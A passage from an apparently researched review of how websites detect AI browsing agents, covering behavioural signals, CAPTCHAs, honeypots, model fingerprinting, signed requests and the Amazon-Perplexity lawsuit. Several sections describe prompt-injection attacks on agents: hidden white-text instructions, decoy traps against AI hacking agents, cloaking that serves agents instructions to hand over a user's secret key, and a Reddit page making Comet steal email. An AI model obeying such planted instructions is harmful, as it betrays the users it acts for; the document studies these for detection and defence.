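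The studies differ on whether local agents that share a computer can be told apart. Wang's browser classifier could not separate three of them, whereas Fayolle's separated its local agents almost perfectly, perhaps with help from cookies and permission settings. Cloud agents were not always easy to identify. Fayolle's classifier recognised ChatGPT Agent from its JA4 code alone, but Operator had the lowest combined score in Kang's study. None of the three studies shows that a site can use browser attributes to distinguish an extension from the person who installed it. A direct test would record many people in their own browsers, with and without the extension in control, and evaluate the classifier on people it had not seen.

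### Whether agents move the pointer

Wang and colleagues found that agents produced a single mousemove event before each click and no pointer path between clicks. Choudhary and colleagues also reported no stream of mousemove events before clicks when Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. However, Kang's team measured pointer paths for most of the agents it tested and described Skyvern's as similar to a person's.

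Much of this disagreement may come from the measure. Kang and colleagues calculated the length of a path by adding up the distances between recorded positions. Suppose an agent clicks at a point 100 pixels across and 100 down, then at another 700 across and 500 down. If it jumps straight from one to the other, the page receives two positions, and the path length is

$$\sqrt{(700-100)^2 + (500-100)^2} \approx 721 \text{ pixels}$$

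A person who moved the pointer in a straight line would have the same path length but might produce dozens of events along the way. An agent that clicks once on a page leaves only one pointer position, so its path length is zero. Browser Use's lack of movement in Kang's data is therefore compatible with the single event per click that Wang and colleagues observed.

The number of events is better evidence than the length, and most of the conflict disappears when events are compared. In Kang's study, Claude and Browser Use both produced many key presses and few mousemove events, and AutoGen produced little activity of any kind. Skyvern is the exception because it produced far more mousemove events than the other agents, more than a few jumps between buttons would explain.

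Skyvern had the highest share of mousemove events on every page the team compared, including the simple email forms. Task design could still account for some of this movement, because one of Kang's pages revealed its button only when the pointer was over a panel, and the FP-Agent tasks did not test hovering.

A difference in version or configuration is more plausible. Skyvern's developers may have added pointer movement between the two experiments, or the two teams may have used different settings. Neither paper contains enough detail to tell which happened. Running both versions of Skyvern on the same page and counting the mousemove events before each click would show which explanation is correct.

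A website that treats a missing pointer path as a sign of an agent would have caught Skyvern in Wang's experiment but might have missed it in Kang's. Kang's classifier could still identify Skyvern from behaviour, with an F1 of 0.92, because it was trained on examples of Skyvern's movement.

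## Tests that make a visitor reveal itself

Most of the experiments so far recorded whatever visitors happened to do. In an active test, the page presents something, such as a puzzle, a hidden field or a sentence that only software would read, and the site records how the visitor responds. This can produce evidence even when a visit has too little typing or pointing to classify, but it may also inconvenience people or mistake them for software.

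### Older challenges and traps

A CAPTCHA relies on a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that people can solve and programs cannot. This worked against older programs, but models that interpret images have undermined it. Language models solve CAPTCHAs at least 80% of the time, according to ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*. The rate varies with the puzzle and the agent. For example, an interactive CAPTCHA stopped most of the agent configurations that Fayolle and colleagues tested.

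A correct answer is also weaker evidence of who controls the browser, because an agent can hand it to its user for the CAPTCHA and then take it back. Many site operators still present a CAPTCHA to any client that looks automated, refuse it access or strictly limit its requests, according to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026). Google Cloud is building risk models that separate agents from other traffic, and wants responses that work against AI as well as simple bots.

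A hidden form field can catch bots that ignore how a page is displayed. The site uses styling to make the field invisible and rejects any form in which it has a value. Simple spam bots fill in every field they find in the HTML. An agent that works from screenshots never receives the field, and one that works from the page's text may see it but understand its label, which is often something like "leave this blank" for screen-reader users.

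Hidden links also expose crawlers that follow every link in the HTML, because these crawlers request a page that no person could have reached by clicking. Site owners usually list that page in robots.txt so that crawlers that obey the file avoid it. A browsing agent is unlikely to open the hidden link because it picks links that seem useful for its task.

Proof-of-work requires a visitor to do a calculation that bots can also do, but that takes a lot of computing time when repeated for many pages. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in the early 1990s to discourage junk email. In a common version, the site sends a random string, and the browser must find a number that gives a hash starting with $k$ zero bits when combined with the string. This takes about $2^k$ attempts, while the site can check the answer with one. If $k$ is 20 and a browser makes 500,000 attempts a second, a visitor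 waits about two seconds. A crawler copying 100,000 pages, with a new calculation for each, would need about 58 hours of computing. A browsing agent already waits several seconds for its model at each step, so the extra delay makes little difference.

### A puzzle for language models to pass

Xu and Li designed a reverse CAPTCHA, a challenge that language models should pass and simple scripts should fail. It is meant for services that welcome agents but want to block scripts that could flood them with junk at almost no cost.

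The test software fills a story template with random names and values, then adds a question about them. A much simplified story might say that a depot received 40 lamps and, several paragraphs later, that a driver took 15 away. The question would be how many remained. The software can calculate the answer directly from the values it inserted, but the visitor has to work it out from the text.

The researchers gave 100 of these challenges, with a median length of about 820 words, to eight language models, most of them small and fast. The models got 772 of 800 answers right (96.5%), and individual models scored from 85% to 100%. A script that looked for text near matching keywords scored 21%, and one that extracted simple facts with fixed patterns scored 4%. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

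A script that is right 21% of the time could get in by trying repeatedly. If a site required three correct answers in a row and the answers were independent, this script would succeed less than 1% of the time. The average model would succeed 90% of the time, but the weakest only 61%. A bot author who learned the templates could write a much better script, so Xu and Li recommend keeping the templates private and replacing them periodically.

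A correct answer shows only that a model took part at that moment, since a script could call a model to solve the challenge and then continue without it. The experiment had no human participants, but a careful reader could presumably answer correctly too. At 240 words a minute, a person would need over three minutes to read the median story, so a correct answer within seconds would suggest a model.

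### Forms that change as the visitor fills them in

AgentShield, a detector that Ali, Karim and colleagues described in 2026, draws out revealing behaviour with forms that change during a visit. According to *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, the detector examines how much the pointer moves, how long keys stay down, and how quickly the visitor reacts to a field.

An ordinary form with five fields shows them all at once, so an agent's model can plan every entry in one turn, and the site records a single pause. If the site instead reveals each field only after the visitor completes the previous one, the agent has to read the page and call its model again for each one. At four seconds a turn, the pauses would total 20 seconds instead of four, and the site could average five reaction times. A person also has to notice each new field but doesn't need to send the page to a model.

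The AgentShield detector flagged all 139 form sessions from agents with default settings and none of 11 human sessions. The human result is weak because six of AgentShield's authors produced all 11 sessions. Even with independent participants, zero errors in 11 sessions would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 24%. Agents whose software generated human-like input passed the same detector, so detection evidently depends on how the agent acts as well as on the form.

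A stricter test might change the page while the agent is acting, so that the agent clicks where a button used to be. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* suggests this as future work and warns that slow connections and assistive technology could cause false alarms.

### Text that only a language model would act on

A browsing agent might follow an instruction written on a page, while a scripted bot may copy the text but will not act on it. The agent's model receives the user's request and the page's text together, and can mistake part of the page for a request. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for a deliberate attempt to cause this mistake. *Mind the Web* (2025) demonstrated that people other than a site's owner could steer agents through comments, adverts and forum posts.

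Defenders can use the same weakness to detect an agent or waste its time. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) used decoys and injected instructions against AI systems that attack computer networks. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested a wider range of 15 techniques, 11 of which relied on false information. Examples include notices that a machine has no known security flaws, fake passwords, and files that point to one another in a circle.

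Some traps exploited an agent's persistence. In one experiment, an attacking agent had access to a file server where a folder called private_docs contained a chain of 250 folders, each inside the last. Over 20 trials, the agent consistently followed the chain to the bottom, which few people would do without finding anything along the way.

The researchers also designed honeytokens, bait data that can be used to identify who has used it. Theirs contain characters that a person and a language model read differently. For example, a web address might end in characters that a screen does not display but a model reads as extra letters. An agent that writes out what its model read then requests a different page from a person who types the visible address. The researchers tested this with a password, comparing the version a person copied from a text editor with the versions four models produced.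 Some characters reliably exposed all four models, while others exposed only some.

For the main test, the team hid 249 messages in 17 kinds of data that an attacker might read, such as web pages, filenames and logs. Three attack tools processed this data using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B. The average success rate was between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. But a message containing false information counted as a success if the tool added the information to its notes, even if this didn't change what it did next.

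A second test measured the effect on complete attacks. One tool, running GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 practice machines three times without defences and three times with ten planted items. It found a way in on 19 of the 33 undefended runs and none of the 33 defended ones. The paper describes this as protecting all 11 machines, but the tool never found a way into three of them even without defences, so only the other eight provide evidence that the traps worked.

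Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then gave the attacker ways to recognise traps. The table shows three of them.

| Attacker's countermeasure | Traps that still worked | Harmless items mistaken for traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – |
| Consulting excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| A prompt warning about the techniques | 1% | 94% |
| Majority vote of several methods | 14% | 25% |

The warning made the agent reject nearly everything, which would stop it from attacking at all. The majority vote was more practical, but the team argues that even this agent would be caught eventually. If each trap works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is

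$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.142$ and ten traps, this is about 78%. The formula assumes that the traps work independently, but an agent that recognises one fake password may well recognise the next.

These agents were attacking networks and had to examine almost everything they found. A browsing agent booking a flight can ignore most of a page, so it may be less likely to read and act on a trap. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

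### Hidden instructions in online surveys

Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys have reason to detect agents, because an AI's answers are useless as evidence of human behaviour. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes one attempt, a pilot study with participants from the recruitment site Prolific in which 45% copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were obviously written by a language model.

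For the main study, with about 1,000 participants, the team added several tests. One question included an instruction, in white text on a white background, to use the word "hazelnut", which had nothing to do with the study.

| Test | Participants flagged |
|---|---|
| Two reCAPTCHA v2 checkboxes | 0.2% could not continue |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 2.7% scored below 0.7 out of 1 |
| White text | 1.6% wrote "hazelnut" |
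| Blocked copying and pasting | 4.7% tried to do either |

Only two of the 16 people who wrote "hazelnut" also had a low reCAPTCHA v3 score, so the tests may have detected different kinds of AI use. The white text also catches a person who copies the whole question into a chatbot and submits its answer. That person may behave normally in the browser, which would explain a good reCAPTCHA score. Nobody knew which participants had used AI, so the study cannot give an error rate for any test.

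Some users evidently got past all of these checks. Several participants gave identical, nonsensical answers even though they had passed the white-text question, had perfect reCAPTCHA scores and had not tried to copy or paste.

Rilla and colleagues also recommend logging keystrokes and comparing their number with the length of the answer. A 400-character answer with five key presses was not typed. But dictation software can produce the same mismatch, and an agent that presses a key for every character avoids it. Blocking paste stops some agents but, as described earlier, not all.

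Questions that exploit a model's weaknesses soon stop working. The psychologists Rodriguez and Oppenheimer proposed tests of this kind in 2024, and by November 2025 Rilla and colleagues had reported that current models could solve them.

### Asking questions to identify the model

A site could also ask chosen questions to identify a visitor's language model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified 42 model versions from their answers to eight questions with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

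Asking a model which model it is works badly. Few of the models gave their correct name, and only one gave its exact version. Others named a competitor, often because their developers had trained them on its output. SOLAR-10.7B, for instance, identified itself as GPT-3. An application's developer can also instruct a model to give a false name.

A useful question has to satisfy two conditions. Let $M_v(q)$ be the answer of model version $v$ to question $q$, let $s$ be the application's settings, including its hidden instructions, and let $d$ measure how different two answers are. Answers from different models should differ as much as possible, so the first quantity should be large:

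$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(M_v(q),\,M_{v'}(q))\big]$$

Answers from one model should stay similar when the settings change, so the second should be small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(M_v(q)),\,s'(M_v(q)))\big]$$

A question helps identify a model if different models answer it differently and the same model answers it consistently. "What is 2 + 2?" meets only the second condition, because nearly every model gives the same answer. A request for a short story may fail the second, because the same model writes a different story each time.

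The researchers started with about 50 promising questions and searched for a small set that worked well together, ending up with eight. Requests that models refuse were useful because the wording of a refusal varies between models but changes little with the application's instructions. Mixed-language sentences and questions about a model's training were also useful, even though models often invented their answers to the training questions. A neural network then predicted the model from the eight answers. The researchers trained and tested it on simulated applications with 60 sets of hidden instructions and varying amounts of randomness.

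In a second version, the network turns the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. Users can add a new model to the database without retraining the network, which suits the web better than a fixed list of models. *Invisible Traces* (2025) combined LLMmap's questions with analysis of a model's ordinary output.

LLMmap identified the models behind applications that answer questions from anyone, such as chatbots. A browsing agent works for its user, so it has no reason to answer eight questions from a website that are unrelated to its task. A survey could include such questions openly, but a shop would have to disguise them or hide them from people, and the agent might still ignore them. LLMmap's accuracy therefore doesn't show how well a website could identify a visiting agent's model.

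### Showing agents a different page

A site that recognises an agent can treat it differently, which may be helpful. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes serving agents pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that takes less computation to process. Other uses benefit the site more than the agent's user. TechIntelPro's *cside Launches AI Agent Detection Toolkit for Websites* reports that the security company cside sells a toolkit that lets businesses change content for agents, pre-select options to sell them extra products and vary prices.

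*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an attack in which a site shows people a harmless page but shows agents a page with malicious instructions. Secretly showing different visitors different content is called cloaking. Dishonest sites have long done it to search engines and security scanners, recognising their crawlers by their User-Agent header, IP address or failure to run JavaScript.

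| Purpose of cloaking | Crawlers receive | People receive | Agents receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher search ranking | A page written to rank well | The ordinary page | – |
| Phishing | A harmless page | A fraudulent page | – |
| Hijacking an agent | A harmless page | A harmless page | A page with malicious instructions |

An investigator can expose older kinds of cloaking by comparing the page a crawler receives with the page a person receives. When a site targets agents, it shows crawlers and people the same page, so the investigator has to visit with something the site recognises as an agent. The agent's user may not notice the attack either, because a hijacked agent can still finish the original task.

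Zychlinski demonstrated part of this on an internal documentation site for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a page that required a secret key from the user's computer as proof of identity. The attack succeeded with all three models tested in the programming tool Cursor: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski reports neither the number of attempts nor the error rate of the recognition step. A programming tool may also be much easier to recognise than an extension in its user's own browser.

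The wider claim, that malicious sites could do this reliably and at scale, is an inference from evidence that agents have distinctive fingerprints. Hidden instructions exist on live websites, and *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites reports of them from Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks. But a page can contain such instructions without checking who is visiting, so these reports are not evidence of cloaking.

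Pasquini and colleagues first identified the model in a simulated application, then prepared an injection optimised for it. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can refine the attack on a private copy without alerting the target. No study covered here has shown a website identifying a browsing agent's model from its behaviour and then attacking the agent with an injection chosen for that model.

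Detection errors harm an attacker less than a shop, which may lose a sale if it mistakes a customer for an agent. An attacker can miss most agents and wait for the next one. The attacker's main risk is showing the malicious page to a person or a security scanner, so the attacker can choose to act only on the clearest fingerprints.

### People caught by traps and agents that ignore them

People can also find hidden text and be mistaken for AIs. A screen reader may read white text aloud, and a blind survey participant who follows the hidden instruction will seem to be an AI. Selecting all the text on a page can also reveal the instruction. Hidden form fields cause similar mistakes when the browser's autofill enters a saved address in them.

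False alarms add up when a site uses many traps. If each of ten independent traps catches 1% of people, about 9.6% will trigger at least one. Flagging only visitors who trigger two or more would reduce this to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting the wary agent in the earlier calculation, which fell for 14% of traps, from 78% to 43%. In practice, false alarms would be concentrated among certain people, because someone whose screen reader announces one hidden instruction will probably hear all of them.

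A further problem for survey researchers is that their tests can affect the people they study. Rilla and colleagues warn that participants who notice a test may suspect that other participants are AIs and change their own answers as a result. People who repeatedly fail confusing checks may also lose trust in the research and put less effort into their answers.

An agent that works from screenshots will miss a trap written in white text on a white background, and one that reads the text may recognise it as a trick. Developers have a strong reason to make agents ignore instructions on web pages, because criminals can use such instructions to hijack them. *WARD*, presented in 2026, is a separate model that checks pages for prompt injections on the agent's behalf. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (March 2026) still described web agents' defences as simple and fragile. As these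 defences improve, hidden-instruction tests will detect fewer agents.

An agent that recognises a trap may still react to it. In the Cloak, Honey, Trap experiments, explicit prompt injections generally made the traps less effective, often because the model detected the manipulation and refused to continue. A website might treat an abrupt stop after a hidden instruction as a sign of an agent, but people also leave pages abruptly. The site would have to show other visitors the same page without the instruction and compare how often visitors leave each version.

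## Evidence from live websites: traffic, blocking and signed identity

Unlike the researchers in most of the experiments so far, the owner of an ordinary website does not know who made each visit, so nobody can calculate a detector's true error rate there. Evidence from live sites comes from companies that sell detection and publish traffic counts, and from researchers who send automated browsers to thousands of sites and record what happens.

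### How much traffic comes from agents

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection to about 1,200 customers, analysed more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025. That December, agents doing tasks in a browser produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from crawlers collecting training data and scrapers fetching information for immediate use. Agent traffic had grown almost 80-fold in a year, but from a very low level.

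The 1.7% is a share of AI-driven traffic, not of all visits. Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots make up 8.7% of HTML traffic allows a rough conversion:

$$0.087 \times 0.017 \approx 0.0015$$

By this estimate, agents account for about 0.15% of traffic. The true figure could be very different, because the two companies have different customers and count different things. A crawler that requests 10,000 pages also adds far more to a traffic count than an agent that books one flight. The December figure is a year old, and agent traffic has probably grown since.

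Both companies sell detection, so they benefit if agent traffic looks large and fast-growing. But they can only count the agents they recognise, and an agent running as an extension in its user's own browser may pass for a person.

HUMAN found that 77% of the agent interactions it recorded took place on product and search pages. The rest involved account pages, logins and purchases. Site owners used to treat automated activity on such pages as a sign of a malicious bot, but customers' agents now do the same things.

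### Why rare agents cause false alarms

Suppose a site has a million sessions, 1% of them from agents, and its detector flags 99% of agent sessions and 0.5% of human sessions. It will flag 9,900 of the 10,000 agent sessions and 4,950 of the 990,000 human sessions, so a third of its flags will be wrong.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of agents, including the rough estimate of 0.15%.

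| Agents' share of sessions | Agents caught | Human sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 4,500 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 0.15% | 1,485 | 4,993 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |

If $p$ is the agents' share, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

With these error rates, most flags are wrong when agents make up less than about 0.5% of sessions. Fixing this requires a lower false-alarm rate. Better recall would hardly help, since the detector already finds nearly every agent. For 99% of flags to be correct when agents make up 0.1% of sessions, the detector could flag only about one in 100,000 human sessions.

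No published experiment on agents comes close to demonstrating such a rate. A researcher would need roughly 300,000 independent human sessions with no errors to be 95% confident of it. The FP-Agent study had 546 human sessions, and Kang and colleagues had 30.

A site can reduce the harm by choosing where to use the detector. Agents may make up 10% of visitors to a sale of scarce concert tickets and almost none of the visitors to a help page, so the same detector would be far more precise at the sale. A site can also choose a milder response to flagged visitors. In the first example, asking them to confirm a purchase by text message would inconvenience 4,950 people, whereas cancelling their orders would lose the shop those sales.

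Repeat visits make the number of people affected harder to predict. If errors fell at random on 0.5% of sessions, about 9.5% of people who visited 20 times would be flagged at least once. If the errors always fell on the same people, only 0.5% would be flagged, but on every visit.

### People whose behaviour resembles an agent's

Errors probably affect the same people repeatedly, because some common ways of using a browser leave records like those the agents left in the FP-Agent experiment.

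| Visitor | What the page may record | Similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who pastes a password from a password manager | A paste event and no letter keys | ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet |
| Someone whose browser or password manager fills in a form | Changed fields and no key presses | Claude for Chrome |
| Someone who navigates by keyboard | Clicks without a pointer path | All seven agents |
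| Someone who uses a screen reader | Clicks without a pointer path, and sudden jumps down the page | Skyvern, Manus |

These similarities follow from how browsers report events. For example, when someone presses Enter on a link, the browser reports a click although the pointer has not moved. None of the agent experiments described earlier included a separate error rate for any of these groups, so it is unknown how often detectors misjudge these visitors.

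A detector could separate many of these users from agents if its training data included them. A person who moves through a form with the Tab key still holds each key for a human length of time and leaves irregular gaps between presses. Someone who logs in with a password manager will usually type or move the pointer later in the visit. Screen-reader users are harder to protect with a special rule, because browsers are designed not to reveal to websites that a screen reader is running. A site that asked these visitors to declare themselves would be asking them to disclose a disability, and an agent could make the same declaration.

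### What popular sites block

For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites with four browser set-ups between 27 February and 2 March 2026. All four ran on Playwright with its default settings and connected from a data centre in Nuremberg. The researchers counted a site as blocking a browser if it returned error code 403 (forbidden), 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable).

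| Browser | Sites that returned a page | Sites that blocked it | Blocked, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 5,550 | 1,521 | 21.5% |
| Chromium, visible window | 6,435 | 721 | 10.1% |
| Firefox, headless | 6,462 | 678 | 9.5% |
| Firefox, visible window | 6,457 | 677 | 9.5% |

The study's own rates are lower, at 15.2% for headless Chromium and about 7% for the others, because they also include sites that failed to load for technical reasons.

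Headless Chromium fared worst because its User-Agent and Sec-CH-UA headers both contained the word "HeadlessChrome". The researchers changed these two headers and revisited 798 sites that had refused only this set-up. Of the 784 that responded, 590 (75%) now let the browser in. The other 194 must have used different evidence, such as browser attributes or the TLS handshake.

The team attributed the error codes at 82% of the 1,554 blocking sites to bot detection, either because the error page carried a known company's challenge or because the site treated the four browsers differently. The other 18% refused every set-up that reached them, perhaps because they reject foreign visitors or data-centre addresses.

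Blocking depended much more on the company that hosted or delivered a site than on the site's popularity. Of the sites on Cloudflare's network, 37.0% blocked at least one of the browsers, compared with 26.4% for Akamai, 16.3% for Amazon and 5.1% for Google. Gundelach and colleagues point out that Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default, even for non-paying customers. In the FP-Agent study, however, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of seven agents. A default that blocks browsers identified as headless may therefore do little to stop an agent that uses an ordinary browser.

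The team also measured how many sites check for automation, whether or not they act on it. Its browser logged every property that a page's scripts looked up, including bait properties named after the traces left by old automation tools. Only a script searching for bots would have reason to look up those names. Of the 7,944 sites with usable data, 46% looked up at least one property that serves only to detect automation, and 34% looked up navigator.webdriver. Nearly a third still checked for PhantomJS, an automation tool that its developers have abandoned.

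All four browsers had navigator.webdriver set to true, but most sites that checked it let them load the homepage. Some of these sites may act only when a visitor tries to log in or pay, which the researchers did not attempt. Others may have shown the browsers different content without an error code.

Many agents would pass the check anyway. Castle, another company that sells bot detection, tested OpenAI's Operator, Skyvern and the cloud service Browserbase, and found that none of them set the property. On its test pages, Castle detected Browserbase from other traces of Playwright, and Skyvern from missing fonts. It could not link the Browserbase session to that company, because the session looked like any other Playwright bot.

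None of the four set-ups in the blocking study was a browsing agent, and no person visited from the same data centre for comparison. The block rates are therefore a fair guide to how often sites block a cloud agent in an unmodified headless browser, but not to how often they block an agent running as a browser extension on a home computer.

### Sites that record typing and pointing

*Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Bara, Tariq and Hengartner) measured how many sites in spring 2025 recorded typing and pointer movement to verify visitors' identities or detect fraud.

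Companies disguise their code, which makes these scripts hard to find, so the researchers modified Firefox to follow the data instead. The browser marked every value that came from a mouse or keyboard event, and the mark stayed with the value through each calculation. If a marked value reached a command that sends data to a server, the browser recorded which script had sent it. In a test on scripts from 15 known companies, this method caught 14.

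Analytics scripts send the same kind of data as behavioural biometric scripts, so the team used classifiers to discard scripts that clearly had another purpose and checked the rest by hand. On 13,278 popular sites, 2,913 scripts sent mouse or keyboard data, but the team could confirm only 50 as behavioural biometrics.

| Pages | Sites with a confirmed script | Further sites with a possible one |
|---|---|---|
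| Main pages of popular sites | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Main pages of US banks | 0.65% | 0% |
| Login pages of US banks | 4.55% | 0% |
| Login pages of other sites | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| Checkout pages of Shopify stores | 0% | 37.08% |

The Shopify figure comes from a single script that loads only at the checkout. Bara and colleagues suspect that the script detects fraud, but found no documentation to confirm this. Similarly, 14 of the 25 popular sites with a possible script were Amazon's sites for different countries, all running the same code.

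These figures probably understate how many sites could study an agent's behaviour. The team looked only for companies that specialise in behavioural biometrics, leaving out those that offer it as one service among several. Its crawler also failed on 3,515 sites, some of which had detected that it was a bot. Cloudflare's Precursor, which makes behavioural detection much easier to turn on, launched more than a year later.

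### The privacy cost

A site has to record humans as well as agents, because it must study visitors' behaviour to tell them apart. If agents make up 1% of sessions, the site records 99 human sessions for each agent session. At 0.1%, it records 999.

The records can also identify people. Bara and colleagues cite an experiment that distinguished 112 people by their typing rhythm without error. Precursor keeps the text private by not recording which keys a person pressed, but it still records the rhythm, which is harder to change than a cookie is to delete.

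Bara and colleagues recommend that companies disclose these scripts, delete the data after a fixed period, submit to outside audits and let people opt out. They also suggest processing the raw events on the visitor's device and sending only summaries. This could work well for detecting agents, since a few totals, such as the number of mousemove events before a click, provide much of the evidence. However, an agent's developer could still forge the summaries before the browser sent them.

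An opt-out is harder to reconcile with bot detection. Agents could opt out too, so a site would have to either accept less protection or treat everyone who opted out with suspicion.

### How Web Bot Auth works

A signed request can identify an agent without any record of its behaviour. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed, uses public-key cryptography, in which a private key creates signatures and a matching public key checks them.

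First, the agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.

When the agent requests a page, its software assembles a short text describing the request. A simplified example for a visit to a shop looks like this:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"@method": GET
"@path": /keyboards
"signature-agent": "https://chatgpt.com"
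```

The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a label for the key, then signs everything with the private key. It sends the result in three headers. Signature contains the signature, Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, and Signature-Agent names the operator's website.

The shop's server reads Signature-Agent, gets the public key from the website it names, and rebuilds the signed text from the request it received. If the signature matches that text, someone holding the operator's private key signed the request. An impostor can copy the three headers, but the copies will fail at another shop because the signed text includes the original shop's domain, and they will soon expire at the original shop.

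The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the underlying method, HTTP Message Signatures, as RFC 9421 in 2024. The rules for applying it to bots were still drafts when the IETF formed a working group on them in 2025.

Of the four agents Castle tested, only OpenAI's Operator signed its requests. Browserbase, Skyvern and Perplexity's Comet did not identify themselves. Castle's test used Chrome 138, a version from mid-2025, but Kang's and Fayolle's teams also recorded signatures from OpenAI's cloud agents in their 2026 studies.

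### For and against relying on declared identity

The strongest argument for signatures is that they almost eliminate false alarms. A person using an ordinary browser will never produce a valid signature from OpenAI's key, so false alarms will not outnumber correct detections even when agents are rare. The check works on the first request and does not depend on the harness, the model or the speed of the server. It also avoids mistaking screen-reader users for agents, because the site does not have to interpret their behaviour.

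A site can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an undeclared agent, since both lack one. Castle notes that agents are easy to block once they are easy to identify, which gives their makers a reason not to declare them. A site that wants to stop every agent would still need a behavioural detector.

A valid signature also doesn't show the user's purpose. Castle gives the example of OpenAI's agent, whose requests would carry a valid signature whether it was completing a genuine purchase for one user or guessing passwords for another.

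Signing requests is harder in practice for local agents, which run on the user's computer. If the private key were stored there, the user could extract it and sign anything. The operator could keep the key on its own server and sign requests there, but it would then see every address the agent visited. The user and the agent may also take turns in one browser, so the software would have to distinguish the agent's requests from the user's.

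Declaring an identity can also harm the agent's user. Shops that charge agents more and sites that attack agents could recognise them without fingerprinting. If sites accepted signatures only from a few large companies, people who write their own agents would lose access.

Browsers have faced a similar problem for decades. Chrome's User-Agent header contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari" as well as "Chrome". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that new browsers copied older ones' names because sites disabled features for browsers they did not recognise. Requiring AI agents to sign their requests would not remove the incentive to pose as something else unless sites treated declared agents reasonably well.

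### Amazon and Perplexity

Comet, the subject of a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, is a Chromium-based browser with an optional AI assistant. The assistant exchanges screenshots and instructions with Perplexity's servers, but only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity's Comet sends Chrome's user agent. Amazon complained that this let the assistant pass for a person shopping in Chrome. On 19 August 2025, Amazon introduced a technical barrier against Comet. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier.

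Castle found a way to recognise Comet despite its headers. Comet adds an invisible button labelled "Stop Comet Assistant" to the page and changes the style of any element that shares the button's internal name. A site can therefore create a blue element with that name and check its colour. The element stays blue in Chrome but turns nearly white in Comet, even when the assistant is idle. Perplexity could defeat this test by changing the button's internal name.

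Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025. It argues that a malicious page could hijack Comet's assistant while the user is logged in to Amazon. The browser company Brave showed that such hijacking is possible by demonstrating an attack in which a Reddit page made Comet steal a user's email. If Amazon knew that an agent had placed an order, it could ask the customer to confirm it. Amazon also argues that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages.

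Perplexity compares its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. On this view, the assistant is part of the user's browser, and a site's operator has no more right to know about it than about a password manager. Educated Guesswork also sides with the user and points out that Amazon has a commercial reason to object, because an agent can ignore the products that sellers pay Amazon to promote.

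The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the group behind Panopticlick, supported Perplexity in court together with Mozilla and others. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that Amazon's reading of the law would let companies veto the tools people use to visit public websites, including price-comparison tools.

A site could require agents to identify themselves and still let them shop, but Amazon's conduct suggests that it would often refuse them. Perplexity therefore has a clear commercial reason not to identify Comet, although this does not rebut the security argument.

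In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

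Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakens site owners' ability to set terms for agents entering their systems, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling decided who accesses the site but did not address whether an agent must identify itself, and Rijo notes that Amazon can still make rules through its terms of service.

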